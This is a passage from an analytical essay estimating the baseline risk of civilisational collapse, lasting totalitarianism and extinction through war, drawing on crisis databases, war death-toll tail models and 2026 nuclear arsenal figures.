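Civil war was therefore common, while collapse was rare, with only about eight cases. Crises also differed greatly. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) finds that the outcomes were uncorrelated with one another, so knowing that a crisis led to civil war, for example, does little to help predict whether it also involved an epidemic or an assassination. This counts against any theory in which breakdown follows a standard course.

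FJehn reports that crises were about as severe in 1850 as in 1000 BC, but this is weak evidence against a decline in the danger, because the severity score adds up as many as 15 kinds of outcome without measuring the scale of each. A war that killed thousands can count for as much as one that killed millions. Population decline is also part of the score, so the slight correlation FJehn reports between population decline and severity is partly built in. The database is therefore more useful for estimating the odds of civil war than the odds of mass death.

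The figures for reform are also hard to interpret. The database defines a revolution as an attempt to overthrow a government in order to create new political institutions, so revolutions and reforms overlap by definition. Governments that reform early may avoid a revolution, which would make reform without revolution look less effective than it is. The 23% is not a rate of peaceful reform, because a crisis without a revolution could still include a civil war.

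Historians had to judge many of the entries in the data for *Navigating Polycrisis* from thin evidence. Hoyer and colleagues (2023) mark each outcome as present, absent, inferred present, inferred absent, or unknown. Crises with mild results probably left fewer records, so the sample may contain too many severe ones. Labels like "collapse" may also be unreliable. Hoyer and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that Egypt's Mamluk empire collapsed soon after a fourteenth-century sultan was murdered. A dynasty did fall in 1382, but Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

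The same paper draws lessons from four societies that avoided the worst outcomes of a crisis. In the United States in the early twentieth century, industrialists and politicians accepted safety laws, wage guarantees and collective bargaining after years of violent strikes. In nineteenth-century Britain, governments extended the vote and expanded aid to the poor while building a state that could pay for it. Both cases suggest that elites can make concessions in time to avoid a civil war if they see it coming.

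But we can't tell how often reform works from four cases chosen because they succeeded. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna where several of the team work, says that wars, conquests and emigration also relieved the pressure, and that England and Rome sent part of their populations abroad. Some of the burden fell on other people. In the same decades that Britain was widening the vote at home, its policies in India contributed to the famine of 1876.

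### Turchin's forecast as a test

In 2010, Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, with unrest in the United States peaking around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of news reports of riots and anti-government demonstrations involving about 100 or more people. The yearly number of these events rose about tenfold in the United States and Britain after 2010, and also rose in France, Italy and Spain.

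The forecast went against the trend, since unrest in these countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years. The study's data end in 2018, shortly before some of the most dramatic events, including the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd and the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021.

This success is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Most of the increase was in peaceful protest. In the United States, demonstrations after 2010 outnumbered riots by five to one, whereas riots had been more common in the late 1960s. The increase also came at about the same time in all five countries, although their earlier peaks of unrest had come at different times. A shared cause, such as the financial crisis of 2008 or the spread of smartphones, would explain this more easily than pressures building separately in each country.

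Turchin had another reason to expect trouble in 2020. American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and extending that 50-year pattern gives the same date without the index.

The result should raise confidence in the theory more if unrest was unlikely to increase anyway. If the chance of an increase was one in two, a correct forecast can at most double the odds that the theory is right. If it was one in five, because of the long decline, the odds could rise up to fivefold. But this is a single forecast about countries that influence one another, and it concerns pressure for unrest, which is very different from forecasting mass death. According to TIME, Turchin thinks such crises typically last five to 15 years, so one that began around 2020 should end by about 2035. If the index stayed high for decades after that without serious violence, that would be evidence against his theory.

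### Could a collapse be permanent?

No known collapse has been permanent for humanity as a whole. Each affected one region, and people there or elsewhere eventually rebuilt states, cities and trade. After the Bronze Age kingdoms of Greece fell around 1200 BC, Greeks lost writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a people from the coast of modern Lebanon.

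That recovery depended on outsiders who still had what the Greeks had lost, and a worldwide collapse would leave no outsiders. But people in Mesopotamia, China, Mexico and the Andes developed farming and states largely independently, so rebuilding without help is possible in principle if enough people survive.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez defines collapse as nearly all of the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government ceasing to work for more than six months. She judges how likely each of three cases of collapse is to lead to extinction within about a generation.

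| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | "Fairly unlikely" |

In the first case, survivors would live on food from shops and warehouses for one to ten years, while fighting over it and learning to farm, hunt and gather. In the other two, a nuclear winter or asteroid impact might also make normal farming impossible in many places for up to ten years, so people would have to rely on stored food, fishing and cold-tolerant crops. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only when the number of people left falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

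Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and a group of perhaps 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth. Suppose 8 million people survive and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others. With n groups, the chance that they all die out is 0.99^n.

| People per group | Groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
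| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The alarming figures in the last two rows apply only if a group of 100,000 or a million people would almost certainly die out, which Rodriguez finds implausible.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If a single cause, such as a new disease or years of failed harvests everywhere, had a 5% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. Rodriguez accepts that her calculation understates the danger if the groups share risks. She also worries that groups might avoid one another for fear of infection and become too small to last.

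Even so, extinction by this route would require a disaster far larger than any on record. One way a smaller disaster could grow is through the collapse of social cooperation, which in Robin Hanson's model adds to the deaths from the original disaster.

### Would a connected world recover less easily?

Some researchers think modern civilisation could collapse even if at least half of humanity survived. Rodriguez cites Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding after a disaster, and several academics in a Princeton group on systemic risk. They argue that industries depend on parts and fuel from around the world and keep small stocks to save money, so a large shock could stop many of them at once. One expert told her that the economy might fail if 40% of people died or stopped working.

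Rodriguez disagrees, and most of the experts she consulted shared her view. She thinks four billion survivors with intact roads and power stations would keep essential systems going in at least some regions.

This dispute matters more for the death toll than for the risk of extinction. If essential systems did fail everywhere in her first case, she expects only tens of millions of people to survive in the long run. The collapse would then kill about 99% of the 4 billion people who survived the initial catastrophe.

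Matters could be worse if survivors lack the skills to feed themselves. Rodriguez gives the example of the Franklin expedition, whose members died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could carry on farming, at least 50 million people would still be able to feed themselves.

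Survivors might also never rebuild an advanced society, a possibility Rodriguez leaves aside. Miners have already removed much of the coal and metal ore that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might be harder than the first. But ruined cities would contain large amounts of refined metal, and books would preserve knowledge that took centuries to acquire.

Recovery could be slow. Growing from 800,000 people back to 8 billion would take about 925 years at 1% a year, or about 9,200 years at 0.1%, a rate still faster than the long-run average before industrialization. Even a delay that long would not be an existential catastrophe unless something prevented recovery altogether. Nobody has shown what would prevent it, so the risk of permanent collapse from social causes alone looks small, though the evidence comes only from regional cases.

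### What has ended totalitarian regimes

Tyranny could ruin humanity's future even if society never collapses. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that they needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state.

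None of the largest regimes stayed totalitarian for long. Caplan attributes this to three causes, which he sets out in passages quoted on Econlib (2005):

- Defeat in war ended Nazi rule after 12 years.
- Succession brought less ruthless leaders to power. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved toward a market economy under Deng Xiaoping after Mao's death.
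- Outside examples weakened the next generation's belief in the system. A regime that isolates its future leaders from freer, richer countries falls behind them, while one that allows contact exposes its leaders to doubt.

Caplan's argument depends on whether these endings were bound to happen. If totalitarian rule always decays when its founders die, it is a temporary disaster, but a future regime might last much longer if Hitler's defeat and the choice of Stalin's successors were partly luck.

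The history of succession gives some support to the view that the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened partly by luck. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, agrees that the main successions in both countries brought in leaders more open to reform. But he argues that Nikita Khrushchev and Deng won through prestige, manipulation and coercion rather than because their colleagues preferred their policies. If more ruthless rivals had been better at intrigue, the regimes might have softened later or less.

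North Korea is the clearest exception to the general pattern. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through two successions and a severe famine, despite having a much richer South Korea next door. The regime has survived partly by accepting the poverty that comes with isolation, which would be harder for a great power competing with others. A small state can also rely on a powerful ally for protection, as North Korea has relied on China.

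### The chance of a lasting world tyranny

The outside pressures would disappear if one totalitarian government ruled the world. No foreign army could defeat it, and its officials would have no freer country to envy. Caplan therefore thinks the main political danger is movement toward world government. He worries that fear of other catastrophes could lead countries to create such a government.

In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. If the yearly chance of such a government emerging stayed constant, 5% over a thousand years would be about 0.5% per century.

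*Stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a similar figure, below 1% over roughly the next century. This is the product of several probabilities, including a 5% chance that a dictator succeeds in making his rule permanent if he has the means and tries. The agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because 80,000 Hours knew Caplan's figure and the two define the outcome differently. A regime that fell after a thousand years would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, since humanity could still recover.

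Both estimates depend heavily on technology. A regime with the average premodern state's 0.5% yearly risk of ending would have about a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 50% chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, seven times lower. Ruling the whole world might reduce the risk by removing foreign enemies, but the regime would still have to survive dozens of successions without losing its purpose.

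Caplan therefore thinks the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. Extending dictators' lives would postpone succession. On Econlib, he also suggests that a regime could use genetic tests to keep people with an inherited tendency toward dissent out of power. 80,000 Hours thinks that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to permanent tyranny rely on advanced AI, which might enforce a dictator's aims after his death. The use of AI to seize or keep power counts as part of the risk that AI adds.

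The risk of a lasting global tyranny without new technology is probably well below 0.5% per century. A would-be world ruler would have to overcome several nuclear-armed states, and every dictator would still die. But the past is an imperfect guide even to this risk, because surveillance has improved. Stalin's police relied on informers and paper files, while a government today can track phones, read messages and recognise faces in a crowd. These tools make organised resistance harder, though they do not determine who takes over when a ruler dies.

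## Estimating catastrophes larger than any on record

The Second World War, the largest war on record, killed about 3% of humanity. The events that matter most for existential catastrophe would be some thirty times larger, and none has been recorded. Researchers estimate their chance by fitting a curve to smaller events and extending it. Many curves fit the known wars about equally well but diverge for larger ones. Published estimates of the chance of extinction through war range from 1 in 1,000 a year to about 6 in 100 trillion a year, so the highest is more than ten billion times the lowest.

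### An average that the record cannot show

Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They scaled every death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, so a war that killed 1% of the people alive at the time counts as 72 million deaths. To the conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values:

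P(W > w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(-1/ξ)

Here W is the number of deaths above the threshold, σ sets the scale, and ξ, the shape parameter, is one divided by the tail exponent. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.59, more than four standard errors above 1, so the fitted curve has an infinite average, which is impossible for war deaths.

They could have cut the curve off at the size of the population, but the standard tools for heavy tails assume that there is no upper limit. So they stretched the data instead. If L is the threshold, H the world population and y the real death toll, the stretched toll is

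z = L - H ln((H - y)/(H - L))

This hardly changes the tolls of real wars but sends the death of everyone to infinity.

| Share of humanity killed | Real deaths | Stretched deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 million | 72 million |
| 10% | 720 million | 759 million |
| 50% | 3.6 billion | 5 billion |
| 99% | 7.1 billion | 33 billion |
| 100% | 7.2 billion | Infinite |

They fitted the unlimited curve to the stretched tolls, converted it back into real deaths, and calculated the average, which is now finite. They call this average the "shadow mean" because it includes events that the curve allows but that have not happened. It is 36.9 million scaled deaths per conflict above the threshold, compared with 17.7 million in the data. The average in the data is lower because a 2,000-year record probably doesn't include some of the largest events that the curve allows.

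The shadow mean is less precise than it looks. Putting Cirillo and Taleb's published parameters into their formula gives about 31 million, not 37 million. Moving ξ by one standard error in either direction gives a range of about 22 to 42 million. All of these estimates are above the average in the data.

A conflict with at least 500,000 scaled deaths has begun every 9.6 years on average, and the shadow mean for these conflicts is 57 million deaths. Together, these figures give an expected toll of 81 deaths per 100,000 people a year, the same as Karnofsky's figure for the twentieth century. On this estimate, the twentieth century, with its two world wars, was about as deadly as the long-run average, though most centuries would be well below that average.

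### Whether bad data could explain the heavy tail

Many of these death tolls are little better than guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb tested how much that affects ξ. They first removed up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold at random, and repeated this 100,000 times. ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the trials, and fell below 1 only when most of the removed conflicts were among the very largest, such as the world wars. They then drew 100,000 new samples from the list, allowing the same conflict to appear more than once, and ξ was 1 or less in under 0.5% of them. Finally, they replaced each toll with a random number between the lowest and highest published estimates, which barely changed ξ.

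These tests work well for random errors and for missing wars of ordinary size, but less well for errors that all point the same way. For example, the Three Kingdoms wars are listed at 38 million deaths, or 19% of humanity, which scales to about 1.35 billion. The low and high estimates are both close to that number, so choosing between them makes little difference. But all of the estimates may rest on the same misreading of Chinese tax registers. Correcting such an error probably wouldn't remove the heavy tail, since studies of modern battle deaths also find one.

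A more basic limit is that resampling can only reuse events that have happened. The fitted curve gives a yearly chance of about 0.12% for a conflict that kills 10% of humanity, 0.04% for one that kills half, and 0.01% for one that kills 99%. The first figure is close to what the historical record supports, but the last depends almost entirely on the logarithm in the formula for z. Another formula that also barely changes small tolls and converts the death of everyone to infinity would fit the 565 conflicts just as well, yet could give a very different chance of killing 99%. Choosing between such formulas amounts to making an assumption about how hard it is to kill the last survivors.

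### How hard it is to kill the last survivors

Hanson addresses that assumption. In his model, a disaster kills some people at once and more through the social collapse that follows. Modern production needs electricity, water, transport and many other systems to work together, and if one fails for long enough, the rest can stop. People also cooperate less. They usually behave well partly because they expect to meet the same neighbours and customers again, and that reason weakens when they may not live through the month. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe might take one to save his life. Others then expect theft to go unpunished, and stop producing things that thieves could take.

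As possible evidence, he notes that the tail is often heavier for deaths than for physical force. Earthquake energy has a tail exponent of about 1, while earthquake deaths have an exponent of 0.41. Large disasters therefore seem to do more harm than expected from their force alone. He adds that social collapse is only one possible reason.

Hanson then asks what happens when the power law for war deaths reaches the size of the population. Let S be the severity that the power law gives, T the total population, and D the number who die. The simplest rule is a hard cutoff:

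D = min(S, T)

The published paper has "max" instead of "min", which must be a misprint, since "max" would mean that every small disaster kills everyone. Under the intended rule, deaths equal S until S reaches the population, T, and any stronger disaster kills everyone. He puts the chance of extinction, which is the chance that S exceeds T, at roughly 1 in 1,000 a year.

His alternative is a soft cutoff:

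1/D = 1/S + 1/T

When S is small compared with the population, D is almost equal to S, so the two rules give almost the same result for every war in the record. They differ as S approaches T. The table assumes 8 billion people and Hanson's tail exponent of 0.41 for war deaths.

| Severity S, compared with the population | Killed, hard cutoff | Killed, soft cutoff | Frequency, compared with S = T |
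|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10% | 9% | 2.6 times as common |
| Equal | Everyone | 50% | Equal |
| 9 times | Everyone | 90% | 41% as common |
| 99 times | Everyone | 99% | 15% as common |
| 80 million times | Everyone | All but 100 people | 1 in 1,700 as common |

Under the soft cutoff, Hanson finds a chance of less than 1 in 3 million a year that a disaster kills everyone. He thinks humanity would also die out if fewer than about 100 people survived close together, because groups of around 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. The chance of leaving fewer than 100 people alive is 1 in 500,000 a year. (He gives rounded figures for a graph, so they do not match the table exactly.)

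The difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3 million comes entirely from assumptions about how much people vary in their ability to survive. The hard cutoff treats everyone as equally vulnerable, so a disaster strong enough to kill most people is almost strong enough to kill the rest. Under the soft cutoff, some people are far harder to kill because they live in remote places, have stores of food, or are healthier or better defended, so reducing the number of survivors further takes a much stronger disaster each time.

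For war, the soft cutoff is much closer to the truth. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that an extinction-level catastrophe would have to reach practically everyone, in every environment where humans live. An army has little reason to hunt down herders in Mongolia or islanders in the South Pacific, and less ability to do so as its own country falls apart. However, there is little evidence for the exact form of Hanson's equation. He cites similar survival patterns in a few biological cases, including an experiment on bacteria and spores under extreme shock pressures.

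Earthquakes show how badly the hard cutoff can mislead. Hanson notes that earthquake deaths follow a power law with the same slope as war deaths but are a third as frequent. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* also finds that the two tails are similar, with a density exponent of about 1.51 for earthquakes. Although the curve describes known earthquakes well, extending it to a hard cutoff would give a chance of about 1 in 3,000 a year that an earthquake kills everyone on Earth. The true chance is effectively zero because an earthquake shakes only one region.

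### Clare's 1% this century

In *How likely is World War III?*, Clare (2022) used a hard cutoff of this kind. He started from Braumoeller's power law for battle deaths, which gives each war at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching 8 billion battle deaths. He doubled this to 6 in 10,000 because wars also kill civilians, so fewer battle deaths would be enough for extinction.

He then applied it to the two hypotheses behind his 45% estimate for a great power war. Under constant risk, there would be about 38 wars by 2100, with a total extinction risk of 2.3%. Under lasting peace, wars are rarer and each is half as likely to escalate to extinction, so the total risk is about 0.2%. The weighted average of the two risks is just under 1% for the rest of the century, or about 1 in 8,000 a year.

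In *How bad could a war get?*, published later that year, Clare and Martin (2022) examined whether battle deaths follow a power law. They found six papers and a book that had fitted one, and the fit was plausible in every case. But only two of the papers had tried other curves, and neither found a good reason to prefer the power law. Clare and Martin also considered an argument by the political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts, because the public turns against a war as it draws more people in and governments can manage only so many armies and fronts.

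They doubted that such limits would hold, and concluded that there is no size at which a war must stop growing. Their main reason was technology, including nuclear arms, engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons. This is a fair argument about war in general but a weaker one about baseline risk, because the most dangerous pathogens and autonomous weapons they have in mind do not exist yet.

The Samotsvety forecasters thought the 1% estimate was too high and gave 0.1% instead. They doubted that Braumoeller's curve would hold for the deadliest wars, because killing everyone in a war seems very hard.

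### Grilo's 6 in 100 trillion a year

In late 2023, Vasco Grilo suspected that the answer came mostly from the power law. He used Correlates of War data on combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 and assumed that one civilian died for each combatant. He counted deaths per year as a share of the world population, rather than deaths per war, because births replace some of the dead in a long war, and world population grew by about 5% between 1939 and 1945.

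Grilo kept only the worst 10% of years, about 20 in all, and fitted 111 types of curve to them. These were all the types available in SciPy, a widely used software library, and he had no theoretical reason for choosing them over others. The table gives the yearly chance of extinction from different ways of using the results.

| Method | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Power law | 1 in 8,200 |
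| Generalised Pareto | 0 |
| Mean of the 100 best-fitting curves | 1 in 760 |
| Median of the 100 best-fitting curves | 1 in 16 trillion |

The power law gives almost the same answer as Clare's calculation, although Grilo counted deaths by year and Clare by war. So their disagreement is mainly about how to extrapolate beyond the historical data. On Grilo's assumptions, about 0.3% of humanity was killed in the deadliest year in the data, so estimating the chance of extinction means extending the curves to a death toll more than 300 times larger, with no data in between.

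Grilo preferred curves that bend down faster than a power law, partly because the most severe events on record often fall below a power law fitted to the rest. Clauset, who commented on a draft, replied that this bend can arise by chance, because the largest events in any sample are so few and scattered that even data from a true power law will often seem to bend at the end. He also objected to ranking the curves by how much of the variation they explain, which is a poor test for heavy-tailed data. More than 100 of the curves explained at least 99.7% of the variation, yet the extinction risks they implied ranged from zero to more than 1% a year.

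### The median or the mean

Grilo's preferred estimate is the median of the 100 answers, the middle value when they are put in order. The mean is about 20 billion times higher.

If exactly one of the curves is right and nobody knows which, the right way to combine them is a weighted mean, as in Clare's calculation, with each curve's risk weighted by the chance that the curve is right. If nine of ten equally credible curves give a risk of zero and the tenth gives 1%, the combined risk is 0.1%, while the median is zero. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt made essentially this point against Grilo. When the risk comes from the chance that the tail is heavy, a method that discards the heavy-tailed curves leaves that risk out of the estimate.

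Grilo replied that a simple mean lets a few extreme answers outweigh all the others, and that medians have done better than means at combining people's forecasts. The second point carries little weight here, because forecasting sites score questions that resolve within a few years, and those scores provide almost no evidence about whether a risk is one in a million or one in a trillion.

His first point is stronger, because the curves that give high estimates of extinction risk have implausible consequences. Any curve that gives a yearly risk as high as the power law's must also give at least a 15% chance that a war that kills a tenth of humanity in a year goes on to kill everyone. Grilo thinks that is far too high. Clare found this approach compelling and accepted that his own estimate might be about ten times too high.

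That is a reason to give such curves little weight, but not almost none. If the power law had a 1% chance of being right and every other curve implied zero risk, the combined risk would be about 1 in 820,000 a year. For the combined risk to be as low as Grilo's figure, the power law's chance of being right would have to be about 1 in 2 billion, and 20 bad years are too few to justify that much confidence about the shape of the tail.

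The median also depends on which curves the software includes. More heavy-tailed curves would have raised it, even with the same data on wars. Clauset instead recommended rejecting the curves that fail proper statistical tests, then treating the rest as a group and allowing for the uncertainty in each one's parameters. Even then, he did not think anyone should trust the results at the far end of the tail.

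### Could evidence move so small a number?

Grilo presented his figure as a prior, an estimate from past wars to be adjusted for other knowledge, such as what modern weapons can do. Clare objected that such knowledge could hardly raise a number so small. To raise 6 in 100 trillion to 1 in a million, the new evidence would have to be about 16 million times more likely if the higher risk were correct than if the lower one were. Clare pointed to the war in Ukraine, the dispute over Taiwan, more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and continuing research on biological weapons. He could not believe that a world in this condition would have an extinction-level war only once in 15 trillion years.

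Grilo answered that people have no reliable intuition for such small probabilities. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 100 trillion are both too small to matter in everyday life, so people have never had to tell them apart. He also made a separate estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war, based on the effects of the weapons, and got about 1 in 2 billion a year, nearly 9,000 times his prior.

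He is right about intuition, but Clare's objection doesn't depend on it. A prior should allow for the possibility that the method behind it is wrong. Greenblatt gave the example of applying the same method to deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years. It would give a negligible chance of an impact that kills a billion people, because the record is so short. For asteroids, craters and telescopes provide better evidence. Grilo replied that recorded asteroid deaths are at least seven orders of magnitude short of extinction, while war deaths are only two and a half short. The gap for war is much smaller, but estimating the risk of extinction from war still requires extrapolating beyond the data.

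### What humanity's survival can rule out

Humanity's long survival is also evidence about the risk of extinction, and using it doesn't require estimating how the sizes of disasters are distributed. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as practically ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance is 10%, which makes higher rates unlikely. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, some 2 million years ago, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

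Only survivors can do this calculation, so humanity's long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that a species must pass some further step, such as inventing writing or science, before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, where the step can come at any time with a constant chance, correcting for survival raises the bounds by at most a factor of about two. This is because, if extinction were very likely each year, the few species that survived to take the step would mostly have taken it early, and so would look back on a short history.

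The correction is large only if science almost certainly could not arise before nearly 200,000 years had passed. The researchers find that implausible because some groups in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread elsewhere. Their bounds also agree with the fossil record of other species, such as *Homo erectus*, which lasted more than 1.7 million years.

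The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over that time, such as asteroids, volcanoes and fights with spears, and not to nuclear weapons or armies that can cross oceans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound.

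Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, shows how quickly the evidence weakens when the record is short. One formula for an event that has not happened in n years estimates its yearly chance as

P = 1/(3n)

Unlike the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 3/n, this is a point estimate. It gives about 2 in a million over 200,000 years, and about 4 in 1,000 over the 77 years from the first nuclear weapon to Baum's paper. The second figure is high because 77 years without a disaster can rule out very little, so it is not a serious estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons.

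Baum argues that the long record is a poor guide even to natural hazards. Hunter-gatherers had no power grids or world trade to lose, so their survival is weak evidence about whether modern civilisation would withstand a large eruption or pandemic. This is a good objection when estimating the risk of collapse, but it matters less for extinction, since humans lived without power grids for 200,000 years and presumably could again if enough of them were left.

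### Which estimates are defensible

The most useful idea from the dispute is to split the estimate in two. The chance of extinction is the chance of a social catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, multiplied by the chance that such a catastrophe goes on to kill everyone. The historical record supports a rate of roughly 0.1% a year for the first part. The second part is a judgement about survivors, and the table shows how much the estimate depends on it.

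| Chance that a catastrophe killing 10% kills everyone | Extinction risk per year | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, as in Grilo's comparison with the power law | 1 in 6,700 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.02%, from Hanson's soft cutoff | 1 in 5 million | 0.002% |

The first row is too high. It treats the last tenth of humanity as hardly more difficult to kill than the first, which is the same mistake as predicting an earthquake that kills everyone. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, which Grilo consulted, gave about a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would kill 95%. Even then about 400 million people would be alive, and Rodriguez thought extinction very unlikely with 800 million survivors and "fairly unlikely" with 800,000. A 1% chance that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would kill everyone is therefore already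 generous. It implies a risk of 0.1% per century, which matches the Samotsvety forecasters' estimate and is close to Clare's after the tenfold cut he was willing to consider.

The lower end is harder to set. Hanson's soft cutoff is only one guess at how much people differ in their ability to survive, and a somewhat different equation could change the estimate in the last row by a factor of ten or more. But setting the lower end at Grilo's figure would mean that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity had less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of killing everyone, and nobody knows enough about how societies behave under that kind of strain to be so confident.

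A reasonable range for the risk of extinction through war and other social causes is therefore about 0.002% to 0.1% per century, though the top of the range is more certain than the bottom. Nuclear weapons could raise both parts of the estimate.

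## What existing weapons do to the historical rates

A nuclear war would count as a social catastrophe because governments would fight it for much the same reasons as earlier wars. Although it would depend on a technology that did not exist before 1945, the danger is part of baseline risk because the weapons already exist.

### Three roles a technology can play

A technology can start a catastrophe, make it possible, or make it larger. A faulty warning satellite could start a war by convincing a government that missiles were on their way. Ocean-going ships made the Atlantic slave trade possible, though they did not give people a reason to enslave others. Machine guns made the First World War larger.

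One way to judge how much weapons contributed to a catastrophe is to imagine the same event with the weapons of a century earlier. The results are guesses, but some are fairly likely to be right.

The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–1864 would probably have been about as deadly with the weapons of the 1750s. The armies fought largely with spears, swords and old-fashioned guns, and most of the dead were civilians killed by hunger and disease. Both sides bought modern Western guns late in the war, and these may have shortened it by helping the government win. The fall of the Ming dynasty had killed about as many people two centuries earlier. Technology did play some part in causing the rebellion, because Britain had used steamships and better guns to win the first Opium War, and China's defeat weakened the dynasty the rebels wanted to overthrow.

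In Rwanda in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority and the people they recruited killed at least half a million people in about 100 days, mostly from the Tutsi minority. Many of the killers used machetes and clubs. Soldiers used guns and grenades against crowds sheltering in churches and stadiums, but the rifles of the 1890s would have been enough. Radio probably mattered more than any modern weapon, because broadcasters urged listeners to kill and told them where to find victims. Without radio, officials could still have passed on orders in person, but the killing might have spread more slowly and more people might have escaped.

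The Second World War would probably have killed far fewer people if it had been fought with the weapons of the 1840s. Napoleon conquered much of Europe and reached Moscow with muskets and horses, and his wars killed roughly 0.5% of humanity, compared with about 3% for the Second World War. That suggests modern weapons and industry made the war up to six times as deadly, relative to world population. Their effect may have been smaller, because Hitler's government set out to exterminate whole peoples and Napoleon's did not. Much of the killing also needed little new technology. German forces shot well over a million Jews and let about three million Soviet prisoners die, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. The two atomic bombs killed up to about 200,000 people, or 0.3% of the war's dead.

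In all three cases, people's reasons for killing had little to do with their weapons. The same would be true of a nuclear war, but nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people within days, which the weapons of the 1920s could not have done.

### Why the baseline is not the historical average

Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 15% of the period since 1500, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out war. An average over the whole period therefore reflects very little of the danger from nuclear weapons.

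The old causes of war still operate. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* describes five that the economist Chris Blattman identified, including leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the harm, a desire for glory or revenge, and misjudgement of a rival. These causes don't depend on which weapons the two sides have, but the weapons determine how much harm a mistake can do.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace after a navigation error near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot turned back before the two groups of fighters met. A border incident could also have started a war in 1862, but no war at that time could have destroyed dozens of cities in a day.

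Existing technology also reduces some old dangers, such as famine after a bad harvest, so the historical average could be too high for some causes of death and too low for others.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were available for military use, and the rest were mostly retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

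The world total of nuclear warheads is far below its peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s, but the decline may soon end. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025, though part of that increase comes from revised figures for Russia. The total including retired warheads still fell, because Russia and the United States were dismantling old ones. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and now has about 620 warheads. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as either Russia or the United States.

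New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Its expiry also made the arsenals harder to track, because Kristensen and Korda had relied on data the two governments declared under the treaty.

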